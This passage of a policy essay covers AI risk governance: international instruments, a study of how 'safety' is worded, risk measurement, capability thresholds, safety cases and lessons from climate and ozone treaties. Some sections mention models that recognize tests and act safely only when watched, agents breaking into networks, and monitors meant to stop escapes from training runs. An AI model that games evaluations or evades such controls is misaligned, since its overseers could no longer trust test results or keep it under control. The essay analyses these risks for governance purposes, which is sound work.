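Other governments and companies have also written risk-based instruments. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The G7, a group of rich democracies, published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A Chinese standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework that September and revised it a year later. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts and a regular dialogue among governments.

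| Instrument | What "risk" covers | Does it bind? | Military and national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, plus large-scale harm from the most capable models | Yes, with fines | Excludes systems used exclusively for these purposes |
| Council of Europe convention | Harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, for states that ratify it, once it is in force | Excludes national defence and lets states leave out national security activities |
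| G7 Hiroshima code | Dangers from advanced AI, including weapons, cyberattacks, bias and disinformation | No | No explicit exclusion |
| Seoul commitments | Severe risks from frontier models, with thresholds set by each company | No | No explicit exclusion |
| China's framework | Technical faults, misuse and effects on society, including loss of control | No | No explicit exclusion |
| UN panel and dialogue | The opportunities, risks and effects of AI in general | No | Cover only non-military AI |

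In the Seoul commitments, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below certain thresholds. This is the most demanding promise in the table, but each company sets its own thresholds, decides whether a model exceeds them, and faces no penalty if it backs out.

The Council of Europe's convention is a treaty, but its duties are general. Governments must have some way of assessing and reducing risks, and must consider whether certain uses need a ban or a moratorium. They have considerable freedom in how they apply the convention to private companies. Two governments could both comply even if one banned a model that the other subsidized.

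Both binding instruments exclude military uses of AI. The EU's exclusion is limited, because a model that a company sells to both hospitals and an army remains under the Act in its civilian use. An AI system built only to choose military targets is outside the Act. These exclusions probably make the instruments easier for governments to accept, much as governments accepted a nuclear safety convention that covered only civil power stations. But they also mean that risk-based law does least to regulate the uses that rival governments fear most from each other. No binding instrument in the table includes the understanding Bessent described, that AI should never take major military action on its own.

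The UN bodies come closest to including every country, but they also demand the least. The UN's AI panel summarizes research, may not tell governments what to do, and has no power over companies and no military role. Even so, the General Assembly had to appoint its members over American objections in February 2026. Alarming language is therefore very unlikely to have been the obstacle.

### Whether "safety" means the same thing everywhere

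Nearly all of these documents use the words "safety" and "risk", but Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that these shared words refer to different things. They compared which words appeared near "safety" or the Chinese word *anquan* in official texts on AI from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025.

Their program moved a window fifteen words wide through the texts, one word at a time, and recorded which words appeared in it together. Common words often meet by chance, so Guo and Zhang used a score that corrects for this, called normalized pointwise mutual information:

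NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both words. The score is 0 if the words appear together as often as expected by chance and 1 if they only ever appear together. Suppose that out of 1,000 windows, 100 contain "safety", 50 contain "health" and 25 contain both. The number expected to contain both by chance is 5. The actual number is five times that, so the score is 2.32 ÷ 5.32, or about 0.44.

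The table gives the highest-scoring neighbour in each set of texts. Its last column comes from counts in the same study and is a useful check on the scores.

| Texts | Closest word to "safety" or *anquan* | Score | Windows with the neighbour that also contain "safety" or *anquan* |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | health | 0.517 | 715 of 975 |
| United States | robustness | 0.383 | 14 of 15 |
| China | stability | 0.242 | 128 of 135 |

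Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a technical system to make reliable, and China as part of the social order. In the European texts, terms such as "conformity assessment" dominate a measure of which terms connect the network, though they are not among the words closest to "safety". In the Chinese texts, words for testing, grading and registration also appear near *anquan*.

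The American result is very fragile. A single use of a word falls into fifteen successive windows, so "robustness" probably appeared only once in the American texts. "Reliability", the second-closest word, has the same count, and the two words may well come from the same sentence. The study's formula and counts imply only about 2,000 windows for the United States, compared with about 7,400 for the EU and 6,200 for China. One of the American texts was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

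The scores are also hard to compare between countries. *Anquan* appears in more than a third of the Chinese windows, and a word that common cannot score highly with anything. The Chinese word for "rights and interests" never appears without *anquan*, yet the pair scores only 0.225. China's low score for "stability" therefore does not mean the link is weak. Some of the contrast comes from translation, because *anquan* means both safety and security, while the English texts use separate words. The European link to health comes partly from a stock legal phrase, "health, safety and fundamental rights".

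Guo and Zhang's boldest claim is that technical adjustment cannot align the three systems, because governments are regulating different things under one name. For example, if a Chinese chatbot spread a false rumour that started a protest, officials in Beijing could call this a safety failure, while American officials might see only a mistake by the chatbot. The two governments would therefore understand a promise to exchange information about "safety incidents" differently. The study is a preprint, and Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do.

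The model that breaks into hospital networks does not fit the claim, because officials in all three places could run the same test on it, even if they reported the results to different agencies. The EU's law also covers more than one object, since it certifies products and separately supervises powerful models. Guo and Zhang's counts reflect this, with "systemic risk" appearing 132 times in the European texts. For dangers like the hospital model, negotiators can avoid most of the confusion by naming the test and the harm instead of promising "safety". They would still have to agree on which test result should stop a release.

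## Measuring a catastrophic risk that has no track record

Before officials can choose the test result that should stop a release, they need some idea of how much harm each result implies. Insurers and engineers usually start from a short formula:

expected loss = probability × severity

If a hospital has a 2% chance each year of a network failure that would cost it €500,000, its expected loss is €10,000 a year. A repair that prevents the failure is worth buying at €8,000 a year but not at €50,000.

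Actuarial risk is risk that people can estimate from the recorded frequency and cost of past events, which is how an insurer gets the 2%. The method requires many similar events, causes that stay much the same from year to year, and agreement about what counts as a loss. Hospital network failures roughly meet these conditions, but human extinction caused by AI does not. It has never happened, and the systems that might cause it change every few months. People also disagree about which outcomes to include, such as a world in which everyone survives but machines make all the important decisions.

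In his 1921 book *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the breakage as an ordinary cost. Knight thought many business decisions were too unlike one another for anyone to calculate the odds this way.

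Many statisticians reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty because they regard a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can hold about a single event. On this view, "a 1% chance of extinction" is meaningful, but there is no track record to show that 1% is a better estimate than 0.01%. Researchers speak of deep uncertainty when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the possible outcomes. The most extreme AI dangers involve deep uncertainty, while insurers may soon be able to count ordinary intrusions by AI agents.

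### Two calculations

Suppose an AI disaster could kill all 8 billion people. One expert puts the probability at 1%, which gives an expected loss of 80 million lives, about as many as died in the Second World War. Another puts it at 0.01%, which gives an expected loss of 800,000.

In an invented example, a government is considering a pause in AI development that would cost $5 trillion and remove the danger completely. It values each life saved at $1 million. Under the higher estimate of the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of the lives saved is $80 trillion, far more than the pause costs. Under the lower estimate, it is $0.8 trillion, about a sixth of the cost. Even if the experts agree about everything else, whether the pause is worthwhile depends on which estimate the government uses.

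The second calculation concerns a developer who wants to show through testing that its model does something dangerous in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 30,000. After 30,000 trials without a failure, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no other failure, to support the same claim.

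Showing that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, which a computer can run quickly if the tests are short. But if people use the model 100 million times a day, a rate just below that limit still allows nearly 10,000 failures a day. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, the researcher Joshua Clymer points out that a fault can be too rare to appear in tests and still common enough to occur in use. A catastrophic fault would need a much lower limit, and showing a rate below one in a billion would take 3 billion tests without a failure.

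### Why AI tests are not independent trials

The rule of three assumes that each trial is independent and that the tests resemble real use. Thirty thousand rewordings of one request aren't independent, so they are closer to a single trial than to 30,000. Random tests also don't resemble attacks, because attackers search for inputs that make a model fail and may quickly find failures that random testing would miss for years.

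AI systems also change as developers update models, connect them to new tools and give them longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running work. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had not captured, so the company paused access and built new tests. In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

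A model that recognizes tests creates a worse problem, because more testing does not solve it. If the model behaves well whenever it detects a test, it could pass 3 billion trials and fail on its first day in a hospital. Sharma reports in *AI Security and Guardrails Take Focus at AI Safety Connect* that the 2026 International AI Safety Report warns of models that perform safely in controlled tests but differently in wider use. Clean results limit the plausible failure rate for one version of a model, on one kind of task, under test conditions. A developer needs further reason to expect the same behaviour under other conditions.

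### Targets and expert estimates

Regulators of aircraft and reactors start by deciding how much risk they will accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

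Engineers show that an aircraft meets the target without flying it for 3 billion hours, which would take a single plane about 340,000 years. They measure how often individual parts fail and design the aircraft so that several have to fail together before it crashes. They can do this because they understand how the parts work.

The nuclear limits are still useful for finding inconsistencies in what people say about AI, although they cannot show whether any AI system meets them. If one disaster would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability of the disaster. The lower estimate in the extinction example, 0.01%, would therefore be right at the British limit for an unacceptable risk if it referred to a single year. An official who rejected the pause as too expensive would then be accepting a risk at the edge of what the nuclear regulator allows.

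Where records are missing, analysts often ask experts for estimates. In a formal elicitation, the analysts define the event and the date precisely, ask each expert for a range as well as a best guess, and may test the experts on questions whose answers are already known. The experts then compare their reasons and revise their answers, and the analysts combine the results.

The Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates of extinction risk in a 2022 tournament. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record on short-term questions, put it at 0.38%. With today's population, the expected losses would be about 240 million and 30 million lives. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates barely converged. Elicitation can show how far informed people disagree and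 why, but it cannot turn their opinions into a frequency. Nobody knows whether skill at forecasting short-term events such as elections carries over to forecasting extinction.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold lets a developer act without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the basic form, in which a developer whose model has a certain dangerous capability must have certain safeguards in place, and delays the model if they are not ready. People who disagree about whether disaster is near can still agree on such a rule, which makes it attractive for negotiations between rivals.

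Thresholds can also lead developers to act on incomplete evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The pause also followed the break-in at Hugging Face, so the threshold alone may not have been enough to cause it.

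Capability tests measure only a proxy for risk. A model that can break into hospital networks is more dangerous where hospitals run old software and criminals are active, but its test score is the same everywhere. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies often leave out safety margins and compare new models with different baselines, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look acceptable while the total danger keeps growing. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, in which case its threshold would depend on competitors' behaviour and no longer measure tolerable harm.

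In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that no developer would cross until researchers could better understand and monitor AI. He wanted to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next piece of text is equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely options, so lower scores indicate better prediction. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not specify the first limit.

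Perplexity is a single number, but it is a very indirect measure of harm. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that they miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. Two governments could agree on a perplexity limit without being able to tell whether a developer had crossed it.

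### Adding up the paths to an accident

Probabilistic risk assessment is a way to estimate risk directly. Nuclear engineers use a fault tree to trace an accident back to its possible causes, and an event tree to trace a first failure forward to its possible consequences. They then estimate the probability of each step and combine the probabilities. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt these methods for AI developers and regulators and produce a report card with absolute estimates of risk.

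A simple event tree for the hospital model might start with 100 attempted attacks a year. If 15% get into a network, 20% of those disrupt care before staff can stop them, and 5% of those disruptions kill a patient, the expected number of fatal attacks is 100 × 0.15 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.15 a year, or about one every seven years.

These probabilities are invented, and real estimates would be uncertain. If each of the three could be three times too high or too low, the result could range from one fatal attack every 180 years to four a year. The steps may also depend on one another, since an agent capable enough to get in might also disable the backups. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide such uncertainty and look more precise than it is.

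The tree is still useful for finding weak points. Halving the share of attacks that disrupt care would halve the deaths, whatever the other numbers are. A large American study of nuclear reactors in 1975 similarly drew attention to small leaks and operator errors, which engineers had taken less seriously than a break in a large pipe. Reviewers later found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its numbers, and in January 1979 the American regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a small leak and operator errors caused the accident at Three Mile Island.

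However, the analysts must know what to put in the tree. They can list the ways to break into a hospital network, but nobody has a complete list of the ways developers might lose control of a system more capable than its designers.

### Safety cases

*Safety Cases for Frontier AI* defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Developers of aircraft and nuclear plants already write them. For AI, the main claim might be that no agent in a training run will break into an outside network. Supporting claims could be that the agents cannot reach the internet, that monitors would notice an attempt, and that staff could stop the run in time. The evidence would include attempted escapes, monitoring records, and timed drills. Reviewers would look for facts that defeat the argument, such as a shared service that an agent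 could use to get out.

The easiest way to argue that a model is safe is to show that it lacks the ability to do serious harm. *Safety cases at AISI*, written before Britain's AI Security Institute took its current name, says capability tests were enough to support that argument for the models of the time. Once a model has that ability, the developer has to argue that safeguards will work or that the model will not use it, and both claims are much harder to test.

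On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include isolating models, keeping records that agents cannot alter, and automatically pausing a run after a serious alert. Developers would also track whether models recognize tests and set a level of recognition at which further work is blocked. The guidelines do not cover deployment.

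By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company's own advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. A hostile outside reviewer would be a stronger check, because anyone whose task is to argue that a system is safe has a reason to overlook evidence that it is not.

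Safety cases have failed in older industries. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger, but the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A safety case lets others see and challenge the reasoning, but that reasoning can still be wrong, and someone else still has to decide what "safe enough" means.

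### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

AI companies have mostly decided for themselves how much risk the public should bear. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that they had no right to. It draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate a risk, and elected representatives and regulators should decide how much of it is acceptable. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he compared with the risks of everyday life.

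Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", or using the terms of safety engineering but changing their meaning. Engineers write a safety case to show that a system meets a target, but Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to help set the target. In other frameworks, developers promise to prevent a "large-scale catastrophe" without saying how many deaths would count as one or what probability would be acceptable. By contrast, industrial standards require that the strictest grade of protective equipment fail fewer than 1 in 10,000 times when it is needed.

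Their main concern is military AI. They argue that general tests of a model reveal little about whether it can safely help choose targets, and that talk of an arms race with China has led officials to accept weaker evidence of safety. If they are right, security language has lowered safety standards in the armed forces, where failures can kill people immediately.

Researchers who work on frontier safety frameworks had already argued for relying on capability thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines a risk threshold by the likelihood and severity of harm, as safety engineers do, and describes it as more principled than a capability threshold. But because estimates of AI risk are unreliable, it recommends basing decisions mainly on capability thresholds and using risk thresholds to help set them. It also says regulators should ultimately set risk thresholds. The Carnegie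 Endowment's article similarly presents voluntary commitments as a way to try out rules that governments could later enforce.

The industry has moved some way towards that view. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on behalf of OpenAI for mandatory national safety requirements based on capabilities. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027, according to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* by the blogger thezvi. In aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and aircraft makers have to meet it.

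Khlaaf and Myers West are persuasive about who should decide, but less so when they dismiss dangerous capabilities as speculative, since AI agents broke into Hugging Face the following year. They acknowledge that a full public decision could take decades, and developers need some rule in the meantime. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, takes a more practical position. She criticizes companies for poorly justified numbers and for having no way to hold a developer accountable when it wrongly classifies a dangerous model as safe, but she proposes revising their safety frameworks or supplementing them with others.

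Starr's answer is also harder to apply across borders. If the US Congress accepted some risk of a worldwide disaster, Brazilians would bear that risk without having voted for any of its members. An international limit would be fairer, but governments would have to agree on a number. The members of the nuclear safety convention refused even a less precise rule when it threatened their old reactors.

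### Whether precaution can do without a probability

Precaution seems to offer a way to decide without a reliable probability. Governments declared at Rio de Janeiro in 1992 that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. An official who cannot choose between estimates of 1% and 0.01% can instead compare the consequences of being wrong. In the extinction example, many people would choose to pause, because pausing wastes $4.2 trillion if the lower estimate is right, while failing to pause forgoes a net benefit of $75 trillion if the higher one is right.

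Planners in climate and disaster policy use a more elaborate version of this method called robust decision making. They test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in most. Ziosi and colleagues consider such methods largely untested for frontier AI.

Risk is hard to measure when the worst case has no limit. The economist Martin Weitzman examined this problem in the economics of climate change in 2009. His argument concerns fat-tailed distributions, in which outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get more extreme. For example, if a disaster that kills 1 million people has a probability of 1%, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster only ten times less likely, then disasters that kill 1 million, 10 million and 100 million people each add 10,000 deaths to the expected loss, and an analyst who ignored the two rarer ones would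 miss most of the risk.

Weitzman argued that people cannot rule out a fat tail when data are scarce, because ordinary observations contain little information about extremes. He combined this with a common economic assumption that a given loss hurts more the poorer people are, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. The expected loss then becomes infinite, and society should be willing to give up almost everything to avoid it. Weitzman did not take the infinity literally, but concluded that the result of a cost-benefit analysis may depend mostly on where the analyst caps the worst case. He listed "runaway computer systems" among the dangers that might raise this problem.

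William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only under special assumptions about the tail and about how bad near-zero consumption is. People accept a small risk of death for a modest benefit whenever they drive, and they would not do so if they treated death as an infinite loss. Robert Pindyck showed that if an analyst limits the loss, a fat tail does not necessarily justify more spending than a thin one. He also noted that societies face several possible catastrophes and cannot spend nearly everything on each.

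The critics are right that an infinite expected loss is a poor basis for setting budgets. Deaths among living people are also capped at 8 billion, although counting all future generations would raise the cap enormously. But Weitzman's warning about missing data still applies, because capping the loss does not show how likely it is.

If a government treats a loss as infinite, any probability above zero justifies the same policy, so evidence that the danger is unlikely cannot change that policy. A government that feared extinction in this way could justify stopping AI development everywhere by force, and one that feared permanent domination by a rival could justify racing to build AI first. Wæver found this emergency reasoning in security language, and Aradau and van Munster found it in precautions against terrorism.

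Governments still have to act before the evidence is complete. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), part of a series that governments at the Bletchley summit requested, reviewed the research with help from more than 100 experts. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", which One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains. Acting on too little evidence carries risks, and so does waiting for more. Better research may not remove the dilemma soon. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, new capabilities are hard to predict, scientists do not understand well enough how models work, and companies have economic reasons not to be open.

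Precaution can therefore support the risk framing when a measure has a limited cost and depends on evidence that people can check. For example, a regulator can hold back any model that succeeds in more than one in ten test intrusions without estimating the probability of extinction. The regulator can allow the model's release once its safeguards work, and the developer can challenge the test. The developer's loss may still be large, but the regulator does not need emergency powers to enforce the rule.

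An indefinite worldwide halt is harder to defend in this way. A legislature could keep a halt within ordinary politics by setting a maximum cost, an expiry date and the evidence that would justify renewing it. But if the danger is a sudden loss of control, that evidence might not appear until the accident happens, after the halt has expired.

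## Climate change: what risk management did and did not restrain

Governments have been taking precautions against climate change since they adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, without agreeing on how probable the worst outcomes are. They have relied on scientific assessment, targets and regular reviews, and very rarely on emergency powers. Corry used climate change to demonstrate riskification, reinterpreting studies that claimed governments had securitized it. Climate policy is therefore the longest test of whether this approach can make governments and companies give up something they want.

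### From assessment to review

The process starts with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988. Its scientists assess published research every five to eight years, and government delegates approve the summary line by line. Line-by-line approval is slow and tends to produce cautious wording, but a government that has approved the text cannot easily dismiss the findings.

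Governments then choose a limit. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they promised to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to keep it to 1.5°C. Scientists can estimate the damage at each temperature, but how much to accept is a political choice, and small island states fought hard for the 1.5°C limit.

Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and must submit a new one every five years. Each country also reports on its progress every two years, and all members review their collective progress every five years. Countries must submit a pledge but are not required to achieve it, and the compliance committee may not punish them.

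The stricter Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave richer countries binding emissions targets, and a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period. The United States never ratified the protocol. Canada, which was far off its target, withdrew in 2011. The Paris negotiators accepted weaker duties to keep large countries in, much as the drafters of the nuclear safety convention had done.

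The members have never agreed on a voting rule either, so their main decisions require consensus. In November 2026, after governments had worked on climate change for 34 years, their annual conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended without an overall agreement. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the final draft acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels, its main cause, and that the European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that objected. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, a report for the advocacy group Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for threatening to walk out and say that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weaknesses on finance.

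### What the process has achieved

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a yearly report comparing what governments do, what they have pledged and what their temperature goals require. The table shows the projections of warming this century from UNEP's last two reports.

| If governments | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| continue current policies | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
| carry out their pledges in full | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C |
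| also meet their net-zero targets | 1.9°C | 2.1°C |

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projected warming was 3–3.5°C, according to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025). Projections have fallen considerably in the ten years since, but not only because of the Agreement. Solar and wind power became much cheaper, and changes in UNEP's methods accounted for about a third of the improvement it reported in 2025.

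Better evidence comes from studies that compare emissions with what would have happened without a policy. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports UNEP's analysis of more than 220 policy evaluations. Electricity-sector policies had cut emissions by an average of 9%, and carbon taxes and emissions trading by 5% to 13%. So ordinary regulation has restrained emissions, but only modestly, and the results vary widely.

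Global emissions still grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), and reached 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 raised theirs by 7.2 billion, according to UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would require a 45% cut in global emissions between 2025 and 2035, but the pledges add up to a cut of 11–15%.

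The slower growth is also only partly a sign that countries made sacrifices. Solar capacity has grown seven times faster than UNEP's scenarios assumed in 2015, and a power company that builds a solar farm because it is the cheapest option gives up nothing. Targets can also require little restraint. Only six members of the G20, a group of large economies, will probably meet their unconditional targets for 2030. India is one of them, even though UNEP expects its total emissions to rise, because it measures its target against the size of its economy.

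Countries can leave the process with little consequence, because the other members have no penalty to impose. George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. Donald Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2020, and Joe Biden rejoined the following year. Trump's second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026 (Climate Resource, *One year on how the US Paris exit reshapes global climate projections*, 2026). That month he also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 convention and the IPCC. In 2025 American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, by far the largest increase of any country. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* attributes the rise to higher electricity demand and a revival of coal power.

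The 2026 projections are worse because of the American withdrawal and upward revisions of past emissions. The withdrawal also affected the gap between pledges and current policies, which appeared to shrink mainly because UNEP had removed the American pledge from its calculations. The smaller gap is therefore poor evidence of progress.

### Attempts to raise the alarm

Some governments thought security language would produce a stronger response. In April 2007 Britain arranged the first debate on climate change in the UN Security Council. China objected that the Council had no expertise in the subject, and many developing countries thought climate change belonged in bodies where they all had a seat. The Council held more debates, and in December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution that would have built climate risks into the UN's work on preventing conflict. Twelve of the fifteen members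 voted for it, India voted against, China abstained and Russia vetoed it.

The sponsors of the failed resolution wanted better information and planning for places where drought or floods might worsen a conflict. The resolution would not have required anyone to burn less coal. Its veto shows how readily a state may refuse even a modest risk-management measure in a forum that deals with war.

Declarations of a climate emergency have done more to win over audiences than to reduce emissions. Canada's House of Commons declared one on 17 June 2019, and the next day the government approved the expansion of an oil pipeline. Britain's House of Commons had passed a similar motion on 1 May, and Parliament made net zero by 2050 a legal target that June. Ministers had already asked their official climate advisers for a new target the previous autumn, however, and the advice arrived the day after the motion.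 The declaration may have made the law easier to pass, but the proposal came from the system of advice and five-year carbon limits that Parliament had created in 2008.

*Emergency measures?* (McDonald, 2024) compares how Britain, the United States and Australia treated terrorism and climate change in the early 2000s. Officials handled both as uncertain dangers that called for precaution and prevention. Yet the governments responded to terrorism with wars and controversial domestic laws, while they kept climate change marginal in their security policy and made no case for exceptional measures. McDonald acknowledges that terrorism seemed more immediate, that a state could act against it alone, and that the costs were different. He gives most weight to the leaders' beliefs, which also influenced how they judged the costs.

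The comparison supports Aradau and van Munster's point that risk language does not guarantee a mild response. The three governments did far more about terrorism than about climate change, though terrorism killed fewer people. McDonald's explanation is harder to confirm. The leaders who cared most about terrorism also had the most to lose politically from higher energy prices, and three allied governments are too few to show whether belief or interest explains the difference.

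Research in Sweden points to the opposite weakness. Halmstad was one of the four cities where Barquet and colleagues found a technical approach and little urgency. Sweden has had a law aiming for net zero by 2045 since 2017, but in 2024 its government sharply cut the share of biofuel that sellers must blend into petrol and diesel, to lower prices at the pump. Emissions rose that year. In Britain, which had declared an emergency, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak postponed a ban on new petrol cars in 2023, also citing the cost to families. Drivers could see what both policies cost, and neither Sweden's calmly framed law nor Britain's emergency declaration prevented the governments from cutting back or delaying them.

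A calm presentation can still make bad news seem less urgent, and a government can manage the consequences of a danger competently without addressing its cause. When UNEP published a report in September 2026 on living with warming above 1.5°C, Climate Analytics complained in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) that the report hardly mentioned phasing out fossil fuels.

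### Protesters and migrants

Critics of climate securitization worry that governments will direct security measures at people, such as migrants, instead of at emissions. In a 2003 scenario written for the Pentagon, abrupt climate change leads the United States and Australia to build "defensive fortresses" around themselves. In 2008 Javier Solana, then the EU's foreign policy chief, told European leaders to expect much greater pressure from migration. If the threat is that displaced people will arrive, a stronger border looks like a solution, even though it does not reduce emissions. This framing also treats people who have lost their homes as the danger.

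The evidence about protesters is less direct. In July 2024 an English court sentenced five activists to four or five years in prison for planning to block a motorway, though the sentences were later shortened on appeal. Swedish prosecutors have charged activists who blocked a road with sabotage. These cases show governments treating climate protest as a threat to public order, but they don't establish that talk of a climate emergency made the punishments harsher. The prosecutors used ordinary criminal law, and governments also punish people who block roads for other causes. The activists were usually the ones demanding emergency action, and officials who agreed that there was an emergency did not conclude that it excused the activists.

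### The Montreal Protocol

Risk management worked much better for the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs had caused that loss.

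The first version of the Montreal Protocol required richer countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Panels of scientists and engineers reported regularly on the damage to the ozone layer and on which uses of CFCs had alternatives, and governments tightened the limits as the evidence improved. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in richer countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The world has now stopped nearly all CFC production, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

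No government needed emergency powers or an enemy to act on ozone depletion, but people were alarmed. Americans had started to avoid spray cans in the 1970s, and the fear of skin cancer gave ozone depletion a personal urgency that a rise in average temperature lacks. The alarm behind the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes was similarly personal.

Ozone depletion was also much easier to solve than climate change. CFCs mattered to a few industries, whereas fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. These companies could develop and sell substitutes. Some substitutes did not yet exist in 1987, so the Montreal Protocol's limits gave companies a reason to invest in them.

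The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members or import products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. Poorer countries got ten extra years and, from 1990, a fund that paid the additional cost of switching. China and India joined only after governments had agreed to create the fund. Climate negotiators need consensus, but members of the Montreal Protocol can speed up the phase-out of a substance by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries, and the decision binds members that voted against it.

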